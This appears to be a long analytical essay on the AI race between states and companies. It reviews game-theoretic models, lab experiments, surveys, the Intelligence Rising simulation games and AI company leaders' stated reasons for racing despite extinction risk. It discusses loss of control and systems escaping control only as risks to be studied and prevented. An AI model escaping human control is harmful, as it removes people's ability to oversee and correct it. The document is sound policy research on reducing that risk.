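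In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing towards superintelligence themselves imply a trust game. People who want the United States to build it first assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed states, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions.

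They argue that both assumptions make racing more dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. AI would also give one country such an advantage only if it improved too fast for others to catch up, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the system obeyed its owners, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions, so a government that raced to protect democracy from China might lose it at home.

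Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting preferences with numbers. A state gets 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. On these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will do the same. They therefore think an agreement could hold even if inspections were far from perfect.

They also give an example in which a state that puts survival first would still race. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It expects a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so racing looks like the smaller risk. This is the third position, that a rival's victory would be worse, and the government has taken the danger fully into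 account.

In this example, whether the United States should race depends on how careless it thinks China is, as well as on how bad it considers extinction. If China would certainly keep control of its system, the United States should hold back once it considers extinction more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance. But if half of China's attempts would end in loss of control, American restraint would leave the risk of extinction at 10% and add a 10% risk of Chinese dominance, so racing would be better however bad extinction was. The United States has little way of knowing how careless China is.

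Katzke and Futerman's argument is weakest for a state that could race alone. With no competitor close behind, the state could spend more time making its system controllable, so going ahead would be less dangerous than in a two-way race. Leaders who believed this might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, which would turn the trust game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Whether the argument holds then depends on whether superintelligence would be dangerous even to a country with plenty of time.

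### When the rival is already racing

The most pessimistic result comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, who models the moment when two states can deploy AGI. Deploying costs *I*. With probability *π* the system works and the state that deployed it gains *V*, while the other gets nothing in the simplest version. Otherwise the system fails and each state loses *D*. A state that waits loses *D* as well if its rival's system fails, so *D* cancels out of the comparison between going first and going second. A state deploys as soon as

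*π* × *V* > *I*.

On average, however, deployment benefits it only if

*π* × *V* > *I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*.

Tan calls the gap between these two points the "suicide region", because states in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. Suppose *I* is 1 and the system has an 85% chance of working. A state deploys once the prize is worth about 1.2. If the state would lose 10 in a catastrophe, it can expect to gain from deploying only when the prize exceeds about 2.9. If it would lose 100, the prize would have to exceed about 18.8. The state deploys at about 1.2 in both cases, so a larger catastrophe increases its expected loss without delaying deployment.

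Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a state that does not strike first can expect to survive as long as its enemy does not strike either. Its restraint removes the danger, so more destructive weapons give it more reason to hold back. In Tan's model, waiting does not protect a state, because its rival's decision can still expose it to the shared risk.

Tan thinks his result differs from RAND's because Abraham and colleagues describe countries that have not yet begun to race. That is one reason, but another is his assumption that if one state waits, a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system just as soon. His model includes a formula in which more time for research makes AGI safer. If one state's restraint delayed deployment by even a few months, the risk would fall and *D* would no longer cancel out.

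The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still matters a little. If the chance that the system works fell from 85% to 50%, a state would wait until the prize was worth 2 instead of about 1.2, because a system that fails brings no prize. Tan expects that smaller AI disasters would not slow the race, since the winner would still take everything. But in his model, a disaster should slow the race somewhat if it convinced both governments that their systems probably would not work.

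The result gets worse if a state believes it is more careful than its rival. Going first then also prevents the rival from deploying a more dangerous system, and this benefit grows with *D*. Suppose a state thinks its own system has an 85% chance of working and its rival's 80%. It deploys once the prize is worth about 0.6 if *D* is 10, and even if the prize is worth nothing when *D* is 20. The government most afraid of catastrophe may therefore be in the greatest hurry to deploy. By the same formula, a government that thought its rival more careful would wait longer as *D* grew, but governments seldom admit to being less careful than their rivals.

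*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion because, in its model, restraint slightly reduces the risk of catastrophe even against a racing rival. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause, and a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but if it does win, there is no catastrophe.

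If the states are equal, the winner takes everything and a small advantage usually decides the race, the model's formulas give a pausing state about an 18% chance of beating a racing one. Pausing against a racing rival therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12.3%. The pausing state gives up much of its chance of winning, which is worthwhile if the catastrophe is bad enough. If winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe does harm *C*, both states race when *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust game, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

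Their formulas give different limits under other assumptions.

| Two equal states | Both race if *C* is below | Each pauses regardless if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, luck matters twice as much | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Sharing the prize makes restraint easier, and so does luck.

Roussel and colleagues name four possible situations. In "Preemption" both states race, in "Trust" each wants to match the other, and in "Safe Harmony" both pause. The fourth, "Subversion", arises when one state is ahead. The leader pauses because its lead allows it to, and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. If the lead is a third larger than the advantage that racing gives, Subversion occurs when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, and the pausing leader still wins 62% of the time. Above 3.6 both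 pause. In this model too, a lead can therefore allow a state to act more safely, even while the follower races.

Roussel and colleagues present their results as an argument for a moratorium, though their "pause" is closer to very careful development. In their model, when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but with no risk. They acknowledge that in reality the loser might continue and build its own. Restraint would then have less effect, because a careful winner might not prevent a careless rival from causing a disaster later. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. This is a reason to examine how they chose their assumptions, though it does not affect the mathematics.

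They also argue that governments are moving towards the conditions for a moratorium, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and Biden's executive order. Researchers and the public have become more worried, but a government acts on what its own leaders believe. If Trump meant it when he called the warnings a hoax, the United States may be further from a moratorium than it was in 2023, even if the danger has grown.

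### When each side can watch and respond

In the models so far, each state chooses once. Real governments can slow down for a few months, watch what the other side does and speed up again. This makes cooperation easier because each can threaten to resume racing if the other cheats.

Abraham and colleagues also studied a version in which two countries repeatedly choose how fast to develop AI, and AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, both earn something from ordinary AI. The countries can agree to develop AI carefully, and to race forever if either breaks the agreement. This threat deters cheating best when AGI seems distant, because a cheater would then face a long period of mutual racing. It also requires that both countries earn more from careful development than from racing before AGI arrives. When AGI seems close, little time remains to punish a cheater, and the prize for reaching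 it first matters more.

An agreement would therefore be easiest to sustain early, when leaders have the least experience with dangerous systems. If governments worry more as their own models approach the frontier, as China's government seems to have done, they may want an agreement most when it is hardest to sustain.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 24 September 2026) models mutual restraint in more detail, but between two companies rather than two governments. Each company can change its speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research progresses at a steady rate that is slower than full speed. There is no risk as long as the most capable system is no more advanced than safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any moment and becomes more likely as the gap widens. A disaster would permanently end both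 companies' profits.

Fudenberg and Koh compare permanent racing at full speed with permanent pacing, in which companies keep the most capable systems in step with safety research. Which of the two is an equilibrium depends on the hazard, meaning how likely a disaster is per unit of time while the companies race. If the hazard is low, only racing is an equilibrium; if it is intermediate, both are; and if it is high, only pacing is.

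The limits depend on three numbers. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*, and safety research advances at a fraction *g* of full speed. The intermediate range of the hazard runs from

(1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*) × *α*.

If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety research advances at half of full speed, this range runs from 0.5 to 1. If it advances at 90% of full speed, the range falls to between 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to support pacing. This is because companies give up less growth by waiting for safety research when it is nearly as fast as they are.

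In this model, the danger depends on the most capable system anywhere, so it does not cancel out. A leader that slows down reduces the risk immediately, even if its rival keeps racing, and the benefit lasts until the rival catches up. When the hazard is high, that short period of safety is worth the lost lead. When it is intermediate, slowing down is worthwhile only if the rival will also slow down once it has caught up. In one example, a leader that slows down, lets its rival draw level and then has to race anyway does about 1.5% worse than if it had raced from the start. It might be worth risking such a small loss to find out whether the rival would slow down too.

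In this model, however, companies keep racing if the most capable systems are already far beyond what safety research can handle, even when they could have slowed down from an earlier starting point. A pause would not make existing systems safe, and companies would lose too much growth while waiting for safety research to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh say that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The companies in their model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and the two researchers note that pacing would be easier to support if companies took wider losses into account. A government that cares about its citizens' lives would presumably have more to lose than a company. Governments may also care more than companies about relative power, since a rival's military gain can cancel their own. In the formula, this brings *β* close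 to *α*. With *α* at 2, *β* at 1.9 and safety research at half of full speed, hazards between 0.05 and 1 fall in the intermediate range, which allows both racing and pacing, as in a trust game. The formula was meant for profits, so it is only weak evidence about military rivalry, but it gives some reason to doubt that such rivalry alone makes restraint impossible.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to maintain. Companies test systems internally before releasing them, so rivals may not learn for months that a company has broken an agreement. If safety research advances at half of full speed, a company that races secretly for a year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. At an intermediate hazard, pacing may therefore last only if rivals discover cheating quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the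 delay. In the Oxford model by Armstrong and colleagues, information usually makes a race more dangerous, but teams cannot change their behaviour in response to what they later see.

Tan agrees that inspections would help while both states are far from AGI, because each could see that it had time. But he expects them to add risk near the end, when a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. He would combine inspections with a promise to share the prize. With *I* at 1, *D* at 10 and an 85% chance that AGI works, the winner would have to give up 37.5% of the prize to remove the incentive to deploy too early. With *D* at 100, it would have to give up about 48%, and no government is likely to share that much of a military advantage.

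### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that cannot agree to hold back might instead threaten to stop each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that a state that made a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, destroy data centres. Knowing this, states would have little reason to try.

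The threat of sabotage penalises only the side that races. In the example with two equal states, suppose *C* is only 1, so racing against a pausing rival is worth 0.7 and pausing is worth 0.5. If the rival could sabotage the project and leave the racing state with the loser's payoff of 0, a 29% chance of success would be enough to make pausing better. This could influence even leaders who think the extinction risk is a hoax, because they would still not want to lose their data centres. So if a government held back under such a threat, that would not show that it had weighed the risk to humanity.

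Katzke and Futerman count the same attacks among the main dangers of a race. A government that thought it could confine an attack to a few data centres might misjudge its enemy and start a nuclear war. If superintelligence did give a decisive advantage, the attacker would also have to act before its rival's project was complete, without being certain how close it was. It might destroy facilities that served ordinary customers, or wait too long.

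A state that feared sabotage could hide its work or spread it over more sites, which would make both sabotage and the verification of an agreement harder. A threat of sabotage is credible only if each government knows roughly what the other is building, and an agreement would require much the same knowledge. If governments can obtain it, mutual restraint with inspections looks safer than threats to bomb data centres, although governments could still threaten such strikes as punishment for cheating.

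### Assumptions that people could check

Knowing whether a second racer adds risk would help most. If only the first superintelligence matters, as Tan, RAND and Roussel and colleagues assume, one state's restraint does little if a rival keeps racing. But if any advanced project could produce a system that nobody can stop, two projects are more dangerous than one. If two independent projects each had a 15% chance of disaster, the combined risk would be about 28%, and in the example with two equal states, pausing would then be better once *C* exceeded 2.8. Governments could compare how often systems escape control at leading and trailing companies if companies had to report such incidents. The comparison would cover only present systems, but it would be better than choosing an assumption for convenience.

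Researchers can also study how long a first mover's advantage lasts. Z.AI's claim to have matched Anthropic's Mythos within months, if accurate, counts against the assumption that the winner takes everything, at least for this ability. Someone who expects superintelligence to improve itself very quickly could reply that the last few months of a race will be different, though such speed would also make control harder.

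Companies could measure how much their precautions slow them down, and how long they use new systems internally before outsiders learn about them. Those figures would help estimate the advantage of racing in the RAND model and the delay in Fudenberg and Koh's. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI by its enormous data centres and specialised chips. This is more plausible for a separate military project than for companies that sell their most advanced systems to the public. Katzke and Futerman also concede that detection would become harder if developers spread training over many sites or needed less computing power. The United States and China could test inspections at a few data centres before either agreed to any limits.

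Nobody can check the probability of catastrophe in the same way, or directly observe how bad a president thinks it would be. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the dangers and benefits alike, and note that different perceptions would change the results. In the example with two equal states, suppose one government puts *C* at 1 and the other at 10, and a second racer adds no risk. The first races whatever its rival does. The second would pause if its rival did, but because it expects the first to race, it does better to race too. One government's low estimate of *C* is therefore enough to cause a race that the other wanted to avoid.

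## Experiments and simulation games

Game theorists assume how much each player fears a catastrophe and then calculate what that player would do. In experiments and simulation games, real people make the choices, so researchers can see whether people race when they know racing is dangerous. But most of the players have been students, online volunteers or AI specialists, and none stood to lose more than a small sum of money.

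### An AI race played for a few pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people £2, plus a bonus of up to £5, to take part in an online study. In the main task, two players, each representing a company, raced against each other. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

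Unsafe choices also earned more during the race. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 point each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. At the end of the race, the winner might lose everything earned in it. The chance was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe a third of the time had a 20% chance of losing everything. Players who tied also faced this risk, but losers did not.

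Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Among the 338 participants in their main analysis, both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time after the first round. A group with a maximum of 10% chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That comparison is not very reliable, because the researchers added the group after seeing the first results and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that allowed for nationality and other characteristics, none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

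Before the race, each participant also chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race, so a taste for risk does not seem to explain that choice.

The rules of the game offer a better explanation, because a player who fully understood the danger could still score higher by taking some risk. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins and can expect about 99 points even when the maximum risk is 90%, because one Unsafe choice in nine carries only a 10% risk. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who always chooses Safe earns 5.4 points. A player who also always chooses Unsafe earns about 61 points on average if the maximum risk is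 10%, 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%.

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at how players responded to each other. If a player had chosen Safe in the previous round and the rival had chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next rose by a factor of about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607), enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind in the race raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

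These results are much weaker evidence than a prediction that came true, because researchers who search their data afterwards for many possible patterns are likely to find some that arose by chance. In the kind of regression the two researchers had preregistered, the rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds by only about 1.3, and neither this effect nor the effect of position was statistically significant at the usual threshold. The effect of position was also not significant in one version of their main analysis, and falling behind did not make players more likely to choose Unsafe if they had just done so. The paper's title therefore claims more than the data support. It is still plausible that people respond to a rival's risk-taking, since players in many other repeated games copy their opponent's last move.

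The experiment resembles a race between states less than its framing suggests, mainly because the risk was private. A rival's choices never endangered a player's winnings, and players often chose Unsafe even though they could have eliminated their own risk by always choosing Safe. A government cannot eliminate its risk this way if a rival's AI system could also kill everyone. If the risk had been shared, caution would have protected players less, which is a reason to race. But each player would also have had a reason to want the other to slow down, and the game gave them no way to discuss it.

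Participants were also gambling with £2, which doesn't show that they would gamble with a country. Their average age was 28, and they decided alone, with at most two minutes for each choice, whereas a president has advisers, intelligence reports and months to think. Those resources could make a government more careful than an online volunteer, or give it better arguments for racing. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, funded Han's work on the project, but the paper plainly reports that its main predictions failed.

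### When everyone loses together

Economists and psychologists have studied shared losses for longer, usually with climate change in mind. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, everyone had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all.

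A student's fair share of the target was €20, which left €20 to take home. If nobody paid anything, each student had €40 but would keep an average of only €4 when the risk of losing it was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. Cooperation was therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90%. Half of the ten groups reached the target at 90%, and the rest narrowly missed it. One group in ten succeeded at 50%, and none at 10%.

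The students who failed at 10% did not neglect the danger, since they faced an average loss of €4 each and avoiding it would have cost them €20. If they had stood to lose €400 instead of €40, paying €20 to remove a 10% risk would have been worthwhile. Estimates of the extinction risk from AI are often around 5% or 10% too, but a government that thinks extinction is vastly worse than what it would give up through restraint is in the position of the students at 90%, even if it considers extinction unlikely. Its difficulty is to get other governments to hold back too, and half the groups at 90% failed to cooperate even though the average loss they faced was larger than the contribution needed to avoid it.

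*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studied what happens when people don't know exactly how much they must contribute together to avoid a loss. Barrett and Dannenberg divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for €0.10 each and another ten for €1 each, and every chip paid five cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, everyone proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

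In ten groups, the students knew that 150 chips would prevent the loss, and eight of those groups bought enough. In ten more groups, the students knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten bought enough. In another 20 groups, a computerised wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200 after the students had bought their chips. None of those groups avoided the loss, and 16 of them bought fewer than 100 chips, too few for any threshold the wheel could have picked.

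The contrast arises because one student's restraint has a decisive effect when everyone knows the threshold, but only a small effect when nobody does. This effect is *d* in the rule from the first section. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine students have bought 135 chips. The last student can avoid a €15 loss by buying 15 chips for €6. Now suppose the threshold is uncertain and the group has bought 100 chips, all of them cheap. One more chip costs €1 and lowers the chance of a loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also receives the usual five cents. The chip is worth €2 to the ten students together, but the buyer loses 80 cents after paying for it.

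Uncertainty also made promises less reliable. When the students knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When they didn't know it, they pledged an average of about 16 chips each but contributed about eight. Barrett and Dannenberg learned from a questionnaire that students had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. A leader's speech calling for caution may have the same purpose, so it is poor evidence of what the government will do.

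Later experiments tested how precise the warning has to be. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes one in which Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds. No group avoided the loss when the threshold could be anywhere between 140 and 160 chips, but 40% of groups avoided it when the range was 145 to 155.

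In their own experiment, Hurlstone and colleagues gave groups of six people $40 each and ten rounds in which to contribute. Some groups knew that they needed $120. Others knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between $0 and $240, and some of these received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. The researchers compared how many groups contributed at least $120, the average threshold. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 made little difference. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 seemed to help more, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement could have been chance.

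| Experiment | Condition | Groups that contributed enough |
|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues | 90% chance of loss | 5 of 10 |
| Milinski and colleagues | 50% chance of loss | 1 of 10 |
| Milinski and colleagues | 10% chance of loss | 0 of 10 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg | Known threshold | 18 of 20 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg | Uncertain threshold | 0 of 20 |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | Known threshold | 9 of 10 |
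| Hurlstone and colleagues | Uncertain threshold | 3 of 10 |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | Uncertain, then a wide warning | 4 of 10 |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | Uncertain, then a narrow warning | 7 of 10 |

AI resembles the uncertain cases, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people can no longer control it, and researchers disagree about whether that point is near or far. Fudenberg and Koh's model of companies that pace themselves assumes the companies can tell when their systems are ahead of safety research. If companies and governments can't tell, these experiments suggest that agreeing on a limit will be much harder, even if everyone wants to avoid the catastrophe. They also suggest that research on where the danger begins could help governments cooperate, although a rough estimate may not be enough.

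People still make some effort under uncertainty. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment bought about half of what they needed, although a purely selfish player would have bought nothing. In the experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, groups that did not know the threshold contributed $101 on average, compared with $119 for groups that did. Such partial effort prevents a catastrophe only if the threshold turns out to be low.

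*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a game in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Communication made cooperative players more willing to keep contributing after their group had fallen behind, but it did not have this effect on players who had been relying on others to contribute. For AI, this would mean that dialogue between Washington and Beijing is useful if both governments already want to avoid disaster, and much less useful if one of them thinks the danger is a hoax.

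In the climate games, no player could win a prize by contributing less than the others, so the games lack the feature that makes AI a race. The AI race game had a prize but no shared loss. A more direct experiment would include both a large prize for the winner and some chance that both players lose everything. Researchers could then vary whether a second racer adds to the danger, the assumption on which the models differ most. Both players would have good reason to race in some versions and neither would in others, so researchers could test whether people notice the difference.

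### Surveys about the race with China

If talk of a race with China makes people care less about safety, leaders who talk this way may be weakening the public pressure on them to be careful. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this in a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, published as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They showed different respondents different messages about competition with China, including a nationalist one and one warning that an arms race could end in catastrophe. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

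Most of the messages did little to change people's answers. The exception was the warning about the dangers of an arms race, which reduced support for investing more in military AI. Many people wanted both investment and cooperation, so a poll that asked about only one would have been misleading. The survey is eight years old, and Americans who have since used AI systems and heard two presidents talk about China may respond differently to the same messages.

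Surveys of officials would be more direct evidence of what governments think. The American national security practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed in 2026 leaned towards caution over speed, but they answered without facing a rival about to overtake them. In the AI race game, people's attitudes to risk did not predict what they did once they had a competitor. In Barrett and Dannenberg's climate game, most students disliked risk, but this had no visible influence on their contributions. An official may therefore sincerely say in a survey that the danger is unacceptable and still vote for speed in a meeting about China.

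### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Simulation games resemble such a meeting more closely. In Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Cambridge and Oxford began developing in the late 2010s, players act as leaders of governments and technology companies while AI becomes steadily more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

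Most games had between 8 and 12 players in four teams. Two teams usually played the American and Chinese governments, and the other two played companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which represented two years, a team could take two political actions that it made up, such as signing a treaty or launching a cyberattack, and decide how to divide its research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer. It could keep these decisions secret. All the teams committed to their decisions before learning what the others had done, and a facilitator then worked out the results, often with dice.

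A chart of possible inventions led up to what the designers call radically transformative AI, which includes AGI. A team that reached this level could deploy its system, and a dice roll determined whether it was safe. If two teams deployed, each rolled separately, and one unsafe system was enough for the game to end badly. A team that held back would therefore have made everyone somewhat safer, even if its rival went ahead.

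Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed deployment over safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The players had heard of the danger. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members are deeply worried about human extinction.

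In some games, the players agreed to pause before anyone reached AGI so that they could check whether their systems were safe, and these games often ended without catastrophe. In almost every game, at least one team became an advocate of safety. But agreements to slow down were rare, and when teams made one, the facilitator would privately ask each team whether it was complying. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity was cheating.

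Races also tended to end in conflict. In quite a few games the side that was behind, usually a government and a company from the same country, attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. Players used cyberattacks, troops and, in a few cases, nuclear weapons. In about a third of the more recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories. The players acted much as Katzke and Futerman expect governments to act if they think a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage.

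The government teams often worried about the wrong things, and some were still occupied with misinformation and data protection when companies were close to building transformative AI. Governments that took strong action on safety early in a game sometimes shifted their attention to other goals later. A change of president from a Democrat to a Republican usually disrupted earlier agreements. Trump repealed Biden's executive order six months after the last of these games, but the repeal was predictable without them because his party had promised it during the campaign.

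Running the game made the facilitators more worried about war. They also came to think that a good outcome often depended on an agreement that whichever country built transformative AI first would leave the other's system of government alone. In the models' terms, such an agreement reduces *L*, the loss from defeat, and so gives the side that is behind less reason to gamble. The facilitators admit that they do not know how anyone could enforce the agreement once one country had the technology.

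### How much the games reveal about governments

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their study. It rests on the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game, decided what happened in it and wrote the paper. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. They refreshed their memories with their own notes, listed the patterns they remembered and then sorted those patterns together in a discussion led by a fourth researcher. Dramatic games are easier to remember than dull ones, so "often" and "usually" in their account may overstate how common the conflicts were. The facilitators had also exchanged experiences over the years, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among strangers would be.

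Some of the patterns come from the game's rules. The designers made companies race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments took the initiative, so it is unsurprising that governments in the game were slow to react. The designers also made AI advance faster than they thought likely, to persuade players that its progress might surprise them. One purpose of the game was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which gave the designers a reason to avoid sessions in which nothing went wrong.

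The finding that nobody delayed deployment is also weaker evidence against real governments than it first appears. A game has to finish within a few hours, so a team that waited on the last turn would never have learned what its system could do. If a team deployed and the dice went against it, nobody would have died. A real government has no last turn, so it could delay for three months, see what its rival did and then decide again.

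The role-play is also hard to interpret because Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked players to act as they thought the leaders would. When someone playing the president deploys a dangerous system, this may show only that the player expects presidents to be reckless. Most of the players were educated people from Europe and North America, and the facilitators noticed that they were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The facilitators also had the impression that China behaved more consistently than the United States and took safety at least as seriously, but this is evidence of what the players imagined about Chinese leaders and almost no evidence of what those leaders think.

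Few players are likely to have held high office. More than half of the groups that booked a game were students, trainees or academics. Others came from think tanks, AI companies and insurers. The researchers list no government bodies, though they describe three groups only as "other".

Officials do play such games, and the records of older ones are now public. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, studied 26 American wargames from 1958 to 1972 in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018). The players, who included policymakers and senior military officers, were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against enemies that had none, which matches what American presidents did in those years. Experienced people can evidently take a catastrophe seriously in a game, so the lack of real consequences is not enough reason to dismiss what players do.

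Players may not show the same restraint with AI. Firing a nuclear weapon is a single, unmistakable act, whereas deploying a new AI system looks more like an ordinary decision, with benefits that are easy to name and a danger that experts dispute. A player who would never order a nuclear strike might approve the deployment after a short discussion.

Games about AI with serving officials would be more informative if the organisers recorded the discussions as well as the decisions. Players who argue about whether to deploy have to give reasons, so a transcript could show whether anyone asked how likely a catastrophe was or how much a delay would reduce the danger. Organisers could also run the same game twice, with and without a reliable way to check that the other side had stopped, to see whether officials who call restraint futile would agree to pause when they could check.

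## AI companies that proceed despite their own warnings

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In December 2026 all three were still building more capable systems. Their position is much like that of a government that takes the danger seriously but races to build AI anyway. They have explained their reasons at greater length than any president has. Some of their employees have also spoken publicly, occasionally to accuse them.

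### The reasons company leaders give

Altman explained his reasoning privately before OpenAI existed. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, made public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "if it's going to happen anyway," it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk was a potential backer, so the email may contain some salesmanship, but Altman wasn't trying to reassure the public or advertise a product.

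Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument about countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that holding back would deprive humanity of the benefits of AI or leave the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

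Amodei also believes that a careful company makes the whole industry safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong, so it is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He says a company that did these things well could publish its methods for others to copy, and its rivals would have to match it to attract staff. He tells people who accept a job at Anthropic to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He calls this a "race to the top", and concedes that it works best for the company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

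Altman's email implies that *d*, the amount by which his company's restraint would lower the chance of catastrophe, would be about zero. Amodei's argument implies that *d* is negative for Anthropic, at least if restraint means leaving the field altogether, because he thinks the world would be more dangerous without the company. Someone who believes this should keep developing AI however bad a catastrophe would be, and their fear of extinction becomes a reason to do so.

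This belief has helped bring more companies into the AI race. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly as a counterweight to Google, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 partly because they wanted to be more careful. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if an industry's total resources are fixed, adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Anthropic's example may have done enough good to outweigh that effect, but nobody can know what would have happened without the company.

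Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter as thezvi, also objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to superintelligence to set a good example encourages its rivals to copy the racing as well as the example. He points out that Amodei admits a company can set an example without being in front. If so, the argument justifies having a careful company near the frontier, but not pushing the frontier forward.

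Hassabis has sounded more reluctant. In August 2025 he told the Guardian that if he had had his way, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer. Though he headed one of the world's leading AI laboratories, he evidently did not think the choice was his.

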